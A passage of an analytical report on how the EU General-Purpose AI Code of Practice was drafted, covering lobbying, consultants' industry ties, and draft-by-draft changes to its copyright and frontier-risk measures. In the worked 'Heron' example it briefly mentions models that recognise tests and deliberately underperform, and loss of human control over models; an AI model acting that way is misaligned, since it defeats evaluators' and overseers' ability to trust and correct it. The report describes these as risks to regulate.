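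This is a better defence than Regnier's. A voluntary code is of little use if no company signs it, and drafters who never discussed their measures with providers might have produced such a code. But Article 56(3) does not prevent the AI Office from holding workshops for other participants too, as it eventually did. The argument from expertise is also stronger on some subjects than others. An AI company may know best how to test its model for dangerous capabilities, but a news publisher knows at least as much about how it opts out and how often crawlers ignore the opt-out. The offer of bilateral meetings was more useful to a company with a large policy team than to an organisation with one person in Brussels. Peukert also has an obvious interest in defending a process he helped lead.

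Technology companies had asked for something similar in advance. In August 2024 the trade association CCIA published *The AIA Code of Practice*, a paper by two lawyers (Padova and Thess, 2024). It recommended that each group's role determine how far it could participate. It also called for planned rounds of exchanges between the AI Office and providers, and warned that companies might otherwise rely on their own compliance programmes instead of joining. It wanted the Code to avoid interpreting copyright law. The AI Office's process matched the recommendations on access fairly closely, but the wording of Article 56 is enough to explain this, and nothing shows that the paper caused it.

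### The consultants and the complaint to the Ombudsman

The AI Office also used an existing framework contract to hire outside help from the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the consultants managed relations with participants, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting.

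All three had ties to model providers:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was working on the Code. Wavestone had also worked with Google Cloud.
- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
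- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to its research priorities.

These ties matter because a consultant who summarises hundreds of submissions can affect what busy, unpaid chairs notice. But the investigation found no slanted summaries, and the interviews suggest that the consultants' work was mostly administrative. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He still thought that they were politically problematic and could compromise the consultants' independence, and that it was important to know whether the consultants had declared them.

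*GPAI Code of Conduct* (Table.Media, 2025) reports that the Commission did not answer the groups' follow-up questions, and that the groups planned to complain on 4 June 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) says the complaint concerned Wavestone and Intellera. The groups argued that the Commission should have rejected bidders with a commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's own tender had excluded firms whose conflicting interests might harm their work.

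The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. When she presented her annual report for 2025, she listed three open inquiries on AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none was about the consultants. Her office may have closed the complaint without a full inquiry, but that would not establish whether the consultants had a conflict of interest.

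Corporate Europe Observatory had somewhat more success with a separate complaint, made in July 2025, about how the Commission oversees the writing of technical standards for AI. The case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026) lists a finding of no maladministration on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that Anjinho still asked for more openness. The case concerned the standards process, so its outcome isn't a verdict on the Code.

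### How the design affected cooperation

The European Writers' Council had trouble finding allies. Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, asked for a full list of the individual participants but did not get one. She told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that "if you don't know who is part of the group, you cannot coordinate". During meetings she wrote down every name that appeared on her screen, and afterwards looked the people up to see whether they were like-minded.

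This is the best direct evidence that the process made cooperation harder, but it has limits. The Commission published a list of participating organisations, and groups such as the Future of Life Institute had campaigned publicly on the Act for years, so a determined rightsholder could have found them. The Council lacked the names of the people attending, including the academics and independent experts who made up most of the plenary. Pfister Fetz also did not say she was looking for safety organisations. Her most likely allies were other rightsholders and perhaps fundamental-rights organisations.

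The division into working groups probably mattered more. Participants could join more than one group, so a writers' organisation could attend the sessions on systemic risk. But a participant already struggling to comment on the copyright measures within two weeks had little reason to spend time on model evaluations. A safety organisation with a small staff had three groups to follow on its own subject. The two sides therefore spent their time with different chairs and documents.

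Participants had a modest reason to cooperate, since a question on Slido needed votes to reach the top ten. A safety organisation and a publisher could have voted for each other's questions, for example on whether companies should publish more of what they told the AI Office. They would have had to attend the same meeting and be in touch beforehand, because participants couldn't message each other during it.

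They would also have had trouble finding anyone to receive a joint proposal. Parliament's negotiators had been able to defend both sets of duties in 2023, but no chair had that role for the Code. Peukert himself concludes that responsibility for the result was unclear because the chairs drafted it, the companies decided whether to sign, the Commission and the AI Board judged whether it was adequate, and nobody controlled all of these steps. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, an MEP who saw possible discrepancies between the Act and the Code contacted the Commission and then complained to the Ombudsman, who asked the Commission for more clarity about the guidelines on implementing the Act.

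A large provider, by contrast, had an interest in every chapter, regular workshops with the chairs and enough staff to follow all four groups. It could tell the drafters which measures it would accept, which might stop it from signing, and how it ranked copyright measures against safety measures. Rightsholders and safety organisations did not attend these workshops, so they could not have known if a company offered to accept measures in one area in exchange for weaker measures in the other. The design of the process made such an offer possible, but there is no evidence that any company made one.

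Rightsholders and safety organisations had not formed an alliance in 2023 either, and the Act had already put their subjects in separate articles, so the separation can't explain why there was no alliance in the first place. The process probably kept the two groups apart at a time when shared frustration might have brought them closer.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quoted complaints about the drafting process from the European Writers' Council, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain. Uuk thought the Commission's attempts to be business-friendly disproportionately helped the largest technology companies. Farrell was milder, and thought the process could be seen as a compromise because the AI Office had included civil society when the Act did not require it to. All three spoke to the same investigators but made no joint demand, so this is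 evidence that they had similar complaints, not that they were allied.

### The confidentiality rule

All 13 chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Peukert's account therefore describes the procedure at length but does not reveal which company asked for a particular change or what the AI Office advised. The declaration also meant that chairs could not freely confirm or correct the critics' version of a meeting.

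Much of the written record is not public. In December 2025 a researcher asked the Commission for lists of participants, minutes and feedback. The Commission's files contained minutes of five workshops and about 354 feedback forms on the first draft, 229 general forms on the second and 158 on the third. The decline may mean that participants were tiring or losing hope, although some also filled in separate forms for individual working groups on the later drafts. In February 2026 the Commission asked the researcher to narrow the request to 15 documents.

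## How the copyright measures changed from draft to draft

The chairs may not disclose who asked for which change to the Code, but the AI Office published every draft, so anyone can compare the wording. Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, the two copyright chairs, were responsible for the relevant sections of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final copyright text is a separate document, their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025).

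All four versions describe how a company can meet Article 53(1)(c), its duty to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party datasets | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" before a contract | Assurances from suppliers, plausibility checks, random samples | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about robots.txt | No commitment |
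| Lawful access when crawling | "Ensure" lawful access | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it | No circumventing of paywalls | The same, in more detail |
| Opt-outs | Obey robots.txt; "best efforts" on other signals | The same | The same | Obey robots.txt and other protocols that meet certain conditions |
| Infringing output | "Reasonable downstream copyright measures" | "Best efforts" to prevent overfitting | "Reasonable efforts" against memorisation | "Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" |

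Much of the argument was about the word "efforts". A company that promises its best or reasonable efforts keeps its promise even if it tries properly and fails. But as Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* points out, the duty to respect an opt-out under the 2019 directive is absolute, so a company could follow the third draft and still lose the protection of the text and data mining exception. News Media Europe, a publishers' association, told Euronews (2025) that copyright law creates an "obligation of results".

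### Datasets that someone else collected

Developers gather some training data with their own crawlers, license some from other companies and download some from public collections. Under the first draft, they would carry out due diligence before signing a contract for a dataset, but the draft only encouraged them to ask the supplier how it had respected opt-outs. The due diligence measure might not have covered free downloads, which don't always involve a contract.

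The second draft spelled out the checks and extended them to public datasets. A company buying a private dataset would seek assurances about the copyright status of the contents, and about whether the supplier had lawful access to them and had stayed within the copyright exceptions. It would then check whether those assurances were plausible. If it lacked good assurances, as it usually would with a public dataset, it would read the dataset's description and analyse random samples.

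Sampling could have exposed a badly sourced dataset, but it would have done little for an individual author. If 1 percent of the items in a public dataset came from pirate sites, a random sample of 300 items would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, which could alert a company able to recognise it. But if the dataset held 100 million items, the same sample would have a three-in-a-million chance of including one particular novel.

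In the third draft, the chairs reduced all this to one check. The company would make "reasonable efforts" to find out whether the crawler that collected the material had followed robots.txt, for example by looking at the supplier's website or sending a request. It no longer had to analyse samples or ask about piracy, and the draft contained no rule for what it should do if the crawler had not followed robots.txt.

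The chairs then deleted the measure. In its place, the final chapter has only a reminder that copyright law still applies to material that third parties crawled. According to Communia's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Peukert had told participants that he and Castets-Renard might drop the checks because every category of stakeholder had criticised them.

The software association BSA had already asked for copyright duties to cover only training data that providers control, according to the summary of its November 2024 submission (BSA, 2024). Rightsholders, by contrast, thought the checks were too weak. In a letter on the second draft, posted on Magazine Media's website, sixteen organisations warned that providers might escape liability by relying on "flimsy warranties" from suppliers in countries where EU rules are hard to enforce.

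That warning was somewhat overstated, since a voluntary code cannot change a company's liability under copyright law. But weak assurances might still have satisfied the AI Office. The deletion avoided this problem but left rightsholders worse off in practice, because it also removed a reason for companies to ask about other people's datasets and keep the answers. A company that relies heavily on such datasets can now follow the chapter without checking where the data came from. The economic think tank Bruegel similarly criticised the Code for focusing on data scraped from the web, which gave companies ways around its copyright measures.

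### Paywalls and pirate sites

The text and data mining exception covers only works that a company can lawfully access. In the second draft, the chairs replaced a commitment to "ensure" lawful access with one to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it. Rightsholders objected that this lowered a legal requirement. Communia's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) made the opposite objection, that the directive might require only that a company not use illegal means to gain access, while the draft required it to actively make sure its access was lawful. Communia also thought that only the Court of Justice could define lawful access.

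The third draft replaced the general promise of lawful access with a rule against circumventing technical barriers such as paywalls. The final chapter extends the wording to any technical restriction that a subscription model imposes. This rule is narrower than the earlier promise but much easier to check.

The measure on pirate sites changed in a similar way. Under the first draft, companies would take reasonable measures to avoid pirated sources, such as websites on the Commission's published watch list. The second draft covered "widely known" piracy websites, and the third covered only sites that European courts or public authorities had recognised as piracy websites. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rightsholders' group, objected in its response, *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, that this would let AI companies scrape every other pirate site, and that court cases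 take a long time.

The final chapter requires companies to exclude recognised sites, not just make reasonable efforts to, but it covers only sites that authorities have found to infringe copyright "persistently and repeatedly" and on a commercial scale. A crawler could still copy novels from a new pirate library that has no paywall without breaking either commitment. The copying might well be illegal, but the novelists would have to discover it and sue.

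### Opt-outs beyond robots.txt

Every version of the Code included a commitment to obey robots.txt. This suits a newspaper that runs its own website, but a songwriter usually cannot control the robots.txt file of a streaming service or a site that reposts the song. An owner who does control the file must block each crawler separately. Rightsholders therefore wanted companies to recognise other signals, such as a notice in an image or audio file's metadata, which stays with the work when someone moves it.

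Peukert maintained through all three drafts that companies could fully commit only to robots.txt, because it was the only international standard, and would make "best efforts" on everything else. Communia found this unconvincing in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), since the directive requires an opt-out to be machine-readable, not to follow an international standard. Rightsholders and Communia, which disagreed about much else, both wanted companies to commit as fully to other standards as to robots.txt.

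Rightsholders largely won on machine-readable protocols for reserving their rights. In the final chapter, companies commit to identify and comply with protocols other than robots.txt if an international or European standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are state of the art, technically workable, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in EU-level discussions that include AI providers. *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, from NEMO, a network of museum organisations, notes that the gain therefore depends on future standards or agreement. Providers could delay a new protocol by continuing to object, though "generally agreed" should not give each company a veto.

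Publishers also worried that blocking an AI crawler might make their sites harder to find through the same company's search engine. The first draft would have required companies with search engines to prevent this. Five weeks later, the second draft only encouraged them to, and the final chapter does the same. A newspaper that depends on a search engine for readers may therefore hesitate to opt out.

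The commitments on disclosure weakened and then partly recovered. The first two drafts required companies to publish the names of their crawlers and explain how they respected opt-outs. The third draft required only reasonable measures to help rightsholders obtain this information, and gave publication as an example. The final chapter again requires companies to publish it, and to give rightsholders a way to be notified automatically of updates. But it only encourages companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, which the second draft would have required. Communia concluded that the final version contained no public disclosure commitments, but this is true only of the copyright policy.

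### Output that copies the training data

A model trained lawfully can still reproduce a protected text. Among its measures to address this, the first draft encouraged providers to make their customers promise to prevent repeated output that was "identical or recognisably similar to protected works". Communia feared that this would require output filters, which could threaten lawful uses such as quotation and parody.

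The second draft focused on the model itself and on overfitting. A model is overfitted when it matches its training examples so closely that it performs worse on new material. According to Culture Action Europe, providers objected that the term was too vague and that some overfitting was necessary for good performance. The third draft referred instead to memorisation, where a model can reproduce particular training content even if it performs well on new material. This was closer to what worried rightsholders, but according to Communia, the chairs reconsidered the term because it has no legal definition.

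Under the final wording, companies commit to safeguards that prevent their models from generating outputs that reproduce training content "in an infringing manner". This covers less than the early wording about similar works, but it drops the third draft's condition that a model must produce infringing outputs repeatedly. Companies' terms must also prohibit infringing uses, though developers of open-source models need only warn users about such uses.

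Communia argued that Article 53(1)(c) concerns what goes into a model and gives no basis for rules on output. If this is right, rightsholders gained a protection in the Code that the Act does not provide. The Code also restored, for copyright only, a version of the duty on illegal output that was in Parliament's text but was dropped from the final Act.

### The providers' case

Providers argued that the drafts went beyond both the AI Act and copyright law. In lobbying papers, industry asked the chairs to delete the second draft's measures on third-party datasets and lawful access, complaining that the measures reversed the burden of proof by making companies prove their compliance in advance.

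This complaint is partly right, because the draft would have made companies document their checks even if no rightsholder had accused them of anything. But a company that relies on a copyright exception usually has to show a court that it met the conditions, and rightsholders rarely have the evidence. A modest duty to keep records therefore seems reasonable, although checking a very large dataset would have cost small developers a larger share of their income.

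Industry still opposed the copyright and safety measures together, as it had in November 2023. In its submission on the first draft, BSA asked the AI Office both to limit the copyright duties and to make risk assessments and audits voluntary.

Providers got what they had asked for on third-party datasets, but the final text's rules on opt-outs and output were in some respects stricter than the third draft's. When Google signed the code, it said it remained concerned about "departures from EU copyright law", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

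### The rightsholders' case

Rightsholders at first supported the process. On 29 October 2024, two weeks before the first draft, 24 organisations wrote to members of Parliament, incoming commissioners and national governments in CIAM's *Joint letter of creators and rightholders organisations* (2024). They accused AI companies of taking their content "on an industrial scale" and asked for measures to help creators enforce their rights and bring about a working market for licences. They also argued that AI services would produce better output if they used high-quality, trustworthy material, a milder version of the safety argument that authors had made in 2023.

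By the second draft, the sixteen organisations were threatening to withdraw their support. They objected to the "efforts" wording and also to the exemptions for small companies, since copyright law has no such exemptions. The chairs accepted the second objection, and later versions replaced the exemptions with a general principle that measures should suit a company's size.

On 28 March 2025, 38 organisations issued a joint statement against the third draft, writing that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft." AEPO-ARTIS (2025), a group of performers' collecting societies, published the statement under a headline rejecting the Code. CEPIC's *From bad to worse*, a separate response from picture agencies, called the draft a serious regression and warned that it would leave journalism and the creative industries unprotected.

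In January 2024, rightsholders had asked governments to approve the whole AI Act, and so had incidentally defended its duties on frontier risk. This statement instead asked the EU to reject the Code, which put the detailed safety commitments in it at risk too. The signatories did not discuss this consequence. If the Commission had agreed and abandoned the Code, it would have lost both the copyright and the safety measures, though it could have replaced them with common rules of its own.

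Fortune (2025) reported that some of the Act's former negotiators had also protested about the third draft a few days earlier, because they thought it weakened the rules on systemic risk. They and the rightsholders both argued that the draft was inconsistent with the Act. But the rightsholders' statement is only about copyright, and its 38 signatories include no safety organisation. The two groups were pressing separately and for slightly different outcomes, since the rightsholders preferred no Code to a bad one.

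Their campaign also went beyond the Code and called for disclosure of individual works. Publishers Weekly describes an open letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen from Creators for Europe United, a German initiative. The letter had gathered 10,000 signatures by May 2025 and demanded payment and "full transparency about all works, contributions, and performances" used in training. Publishers repeated the demand on 20 May at an event in the European Parliament. Its hosts included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act.

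A list of every title would give authors the evidence they lack, but it would be far more detailed than the summary that recital 107 describes. It would also be hard to compile, because crawled web pages lack reliable information about who owns each text or picture. The publishers had a stronger argument for a complete list of sources, which companies can produce much more easily.

On 30 July 2025, 40 rightsholder organisations also rejected the final package, calling it a "betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives" in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). They said that the authorities had largely ignored their feedback, which benefited only AI companies. This is too harsh on the copyright chapter, where the final draft had strengthened the commitments on piracy, opt-outs and complaints. Slaughter and May judged that many of the last changes favoured rightsholders.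 The rightsholders had a stronger case against the template for training-content summaries, which their statement also covered.

### The third view

Communia took part in the same working group and agreed with rightsholders on some subjects and with providers on others. It wanted opt-outs to work, so it supported firm commitments to new protocols and more disclosure. It had also welcomed the second draft's distinction between private and public datasets. Communia argued in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025) that a copyright policy should deal with how companies use data in training, however they acquired it.

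Communia wanted AI companies to reveal their sources but also to keep their right to mine text. It opposed measures that might narrow the exceptions to copyright or restrict what people could do with a model, so it criticised the draft measures on lawful access and similar output, where rightsholders wanted more protection. The disagreement over disclosure was therefore not simply between supporters and opponents of copyright.

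Communia proposed that the public version of a company's copyright policy list at least the pirate sites the company excluded, the crawlers it used, and the opt-out systems it respected, with the date from which it had respected each one. The dates would have helped a photographer who had used a particular opt-out notice since 2022 learn whether a company respected such notices when it collected its data. The final chapter requires companies to publish information on their crawlers and opt-out systems, but not the full list that Communia wanted.

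### The training-content summary

The AI Office itself wrote the template for the summary, as Article 53(1)(d) requires, and even providers that refuse to sign the Code must use the template. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

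As Communia observed, the AI Office could decide what the template contained, but its preliminary outline was cautious. Companies would name only the top 10 percent of the internet domains they had taken content from, and only their "main/large" datasets. In the consultation, rightsholders and civil society organisations asked for complete lists of both. Providers opposed naming any domains and wanted to decide for themselves which datasets were large.

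The French culture ministry published its own proposal for a template in December 2024, before the AI Office's consultation closed. With this proposal, France remained involved in the dispute over business secrecy that it had helped leave open when it voted for the Act.

The Commission's final template, published in late July 2025, kept the 10 percent limit and ranks domains by how much content the provider took from each. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers must also name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources in more general terms, such as licensed data, user data and AI-generated data.

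If a company took content from two million domains, it would list 200,000 of them. A large newspaper could probably find its own site there, but a small poetry magazine would probably be among the 1.8 million unlisted domains. Even the newspaper would not learn which articles the company had copied, or whether it had also found them elsewhere. Both could learn something about the company's habits from the list, for example if it included a well-known pirate site, but the magazine would have no evidence of whether the company had copied its poems.

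Providers did not get everything they wanted, since they had to name some domains. But rightsholders lost on the point that mattered most to them, even though no company could refuse the template. The providers' leverage over the Code therefore cannot fully explain the limited disclosure. Recital 107 and the Commission's 2024 promise to France had already called for taking business secrets into account.

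### What rightsholders gained over Article 53

The Code's main contribution was to turn two Article 53 duties, having a copyright policy and respecting opt-outs, into actions that outsiders can partly check. A publisher can check its server records to see whether a crawler obeyed robots.txt, compare the crawler's name with the published information, and complain if the two don't match.

Rightsholders also gained a stronger complaints procedure. The first draft only encouraged companies to accept complaints. The final chapter requires companies to act on them diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats an earlier one. However, the procedure covers only breaches of the Code, while the second draft would have covered any unauthorised use of a work. An author whose book came from a third party's dataset may therefore have no breach to complain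 about.

The commitment on output is probably the most valuable addition, because Article 53 does not mention output. Rightsholders can test compliance without knowing anything about the training data, by trying to make a model reproduce their work. But the Code gives them no right to payment, no list of works and no check on third-party datasets, and its commitments bind only companies that sign it.

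Rightsholders also feared that regulators would treat the Code's specific commitments as the limit of a company's duties. Article 53 requires companies to have a policy for complying with all of EU copyright law, however they obtained their data, while most of the final chapter concerns crawling. The chairs tried to prevent this by writing that adherence to the Code "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law, which leaves authors free to sue. But the AI Office enforces Article 53. If it treats following the chapter as sufficient and doesn't ask signatories about purchased or downloaded data, authors will get less help from the regulator than the Act's wording allows.

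## How the frontier-risk measures changed from draft to draft

Nine of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs drafted the measures for Article 55, which cover only models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text in full. The measures regulate a company's procedures more than its results. The company decides how much risk it will accept, but it must do so in advance, test its model against that level and explain the outcome to the AI Office.

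### One model, step by step

Suppose a company is training a model called Heron with 5 × 10^25 operations and wants to release it in Europe on 1 October. That much compute is above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the company notifies the Commission. It has also signed the chapter.

Heron's maker must first write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it manages systemic risk in all its models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote a template for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Heron's maker must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, so by 17 September at the latest. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

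In its framework, the company defines its own risk tiers, based mainly on capability, and describes the safeguards that each one requires. For biological weapons, tier 1 might include a model that explains textbook biology, and tier 2 a model that gives a person with basic training substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

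The company then identifies Heron's risks. It must always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control (people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model); large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios, such as an extremist group asking Heron for help with a pathogen.

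To analyse a risk, the company gathers outside information such as research and records of past incidents, tests Heron, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out Heron's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also guard against the model recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must normally run tests too.

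Suppose Heron reaches tier 2 in tests with its safeguards off, and the company considers this unacceptable. The company could train Heron to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers or limit access to vetted users. It then repeats the assessment and may release Heron only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for error in case, for example, users learn to get around the filter.

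A thief who copied Heron's weights could remove the safeguards, so the company must also decide which attackers its security should withstand. These must include at least disloyal insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The security commitment does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model.

The chapter requires companies to assign responsibility for these measures. It distinguishes between overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring how others manage it, and checking that these arrangements work. A company can comply by assigning the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs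 clarification.

By 1 October the company must give the AI Office a Model Report on Heron. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make them unacceptable. It also includes at least five random examples of Heron's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the model.

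After the release, the company monitors how people use Heron. If an attacker uses it to disrupt a power grid seriously and irreversibly, the company must report this within two days of learning that Heron was involved. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. It updates its report every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

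### What changed between the drafts

The basic sequence of framework, assessment, mitigation and reporting was already in the second draft. The drafters changed the following points more substantially.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every company must assess | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; manipulation; loss of human oversight; large-scale illegal discrimination | The same without discrimination | The same four as in the third draft |
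| Other risks | Companies consider a list of further risks | Companies consider them if foreseeable, and select those specific to high-impact capabilities | Companies must search five broad types of risk, but the same test of specificity applies |
| External evaluation before release | Only under certain conditions | The default, unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | The default, with two exceptions |
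| Risk tiers | For every identified risk, on a comparable scale where possible | Mandatory only for the selected risks, with no common scale | For every identified risk, with some flexibility outside the four; no common scale |

### Discrimination leaves the list

The first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight, which left five risks that every company had to assess. It put risks to privacy, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and other harms on a second list of "additional risks for consideration". A company had to consider these but could conclude that they were not systemic risks for its model.

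Discrimination was still on the mandatory list. The draft gave the example of a biased model that many organisations use for important automated decisions, or whose bias carries over into the products other firms build with it. It excluded intentional misuse.

Google and Microsoft then asked for discrimination to become an optional risk to assess. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that the companies had sent to EU governments, and found that both companies made this request in identical words. The two groups concluded that the companies had coordinated their positions in detail. That is the most likely explanation, although they might have copied the wording from a trade association.

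As they had asked, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration". A provider would need to assess a risk on that list further only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

The order of events suggests that the lobbying worked but does not prove it. The chairs had their own legal argument for the change, and the AI Office had already warned in the second draft that the list might belong in its guidelines instead. The AI Office reasoned that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code.

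### The case for a narrow list

The legal argument starts from Article 3(65) of the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Another clause defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Even a small, old model can reject job applicants because of their ethnicity, so that harm does not seem specific to high-impact capabilities, whereas far fewer models could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

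The chairs also argued that other laws deal better with the optional risks. They named the Act's own rules on AI systems, data protection law, the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which regulates the largest technology companies' core services). According to the critics' letter of April 2025, defenders of the draft also said it would make compliance easier by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used.

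The chairs still held the narrow view after they finished. In a statement the Future of Life Institute published with the final chapter, they asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had assumed the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and worried that the compute threshold would soon include hundreds of models.

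### The objection of the rights organisations

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, is the most detailed reply. It points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and that recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. In CDT's view, the Act links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A bias in a model that underlies thousands of products can do more harm than the same bias in a model few people use.

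CDT also disputed that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research which found that making models larger can increase their prejudice against African-American English, even as they get better at understanding the dialect. The research covers only one kind of bias and does not show that only frontier models have the problem, but it undermines the assumption that bias can be set aside without testing whether it grows with capability.

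CDT's criticism of the argument that other laws already cover these risks is even stronger. Most of the Act's protections for rights apply to finished AI systems, not to models, and many products built on a frontier model will not count as high-risk. Even when one does, its maker usually can't redesign the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act doesn't require any assessment of risks to fundamental rights. Safety and rights organisations had used much the same reasoning in their joint letter of October 2022.

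On 25 March 2025, people who had negotiated the Act, including Parliament's negotiators and a representative of the Spanish presidency, joined the protest by writing to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Corporate Europe Observatory counts eight current and former MEPs who expressed "great concern" about the loophole. The negotiators knew what they had meant the definition to cover, but their letter could not change its wording, which mentions both fundamental rights and high-impact capabilities.

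In April, 16 organisations and individuals sent Virkkunen 5Rights Foundation's joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*. 5Rights works on children's rights online, and the letter gives as much weight to child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as to discrimination. The signatories answered the practical argument by writing that all but one of the company frameworks the chairs had cited failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. If the chairs used those frameworks to decide which risks mattered, companies that had ignored a problem could avoid a duty to address it.

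The signatories also feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Their letter includes no direct evidence of this, but the drafters did need companies to sign the Code.

Some academics think the problem lies in the Act itself. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out that systemic risk in finance concerns how failures spread between institutions, not how powerful any one institution is. They see no clear reason why large-scale discrimination or manipulation should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

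This criticism partly supports the chairs, because it implies that they applied a narrow definition written by legislators. But manipulation stayed on the mandatory list even though less advanced models can also be used for it, so the specificity test does not fully explain why one risk remained and the other did not. Manipulation may depend more than the other risk on a model's persuasive ability, but the difference is one of degree.

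### What the final list restored

The critics had asked for fundamental rights and child protection to appear in the list of types of systemic risk. The July text lists fundamental rights as one of the five types but covers child protection only through examples, and it does not put discrimination back among the four specified risks. Companies must search for risks of each type and draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. An earlier version of METR's template, based on the final chapter, accordingly has a developer review risks to fundamental rights and freedom of expression.

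Heron's maker would therefore have to consider whether the model could cause discrimination across Europe if many employers used it to rank applicants. The company could still conclude that the risk was not specific to Heron's advanced capabilities because older models were just as biased. But it would have to tell the AI Office in its report how it had identified risks, and the Office could question that conclusion. If tests showed that Heron was more biased than its smaller predecessors, the company would find it harder to exclude the risk from its assessment.

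Rights organisations also gained in incident reporting. The second draft would have had companies concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure, and did not include breaches of fundamental-rights law among its examples. The final chapter gives companies 15 days to report these breaches. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works with video and technology, welcomed the Code's "clearer, more comprehensive approach" to systemic risk but remained concerned that the drafters had put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests on rights.

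### Where the safety organisations stood

Two safety organisations, The Future Society and Pour Demain, openly opposed the narrowing by signing the April letter. The Ada Lovelace Institute, whose work covers safety and rights, also signed. The Future Society had signed the October 2022 letter too, so at least part of the earlier alliance between safety and rights organisations survived.

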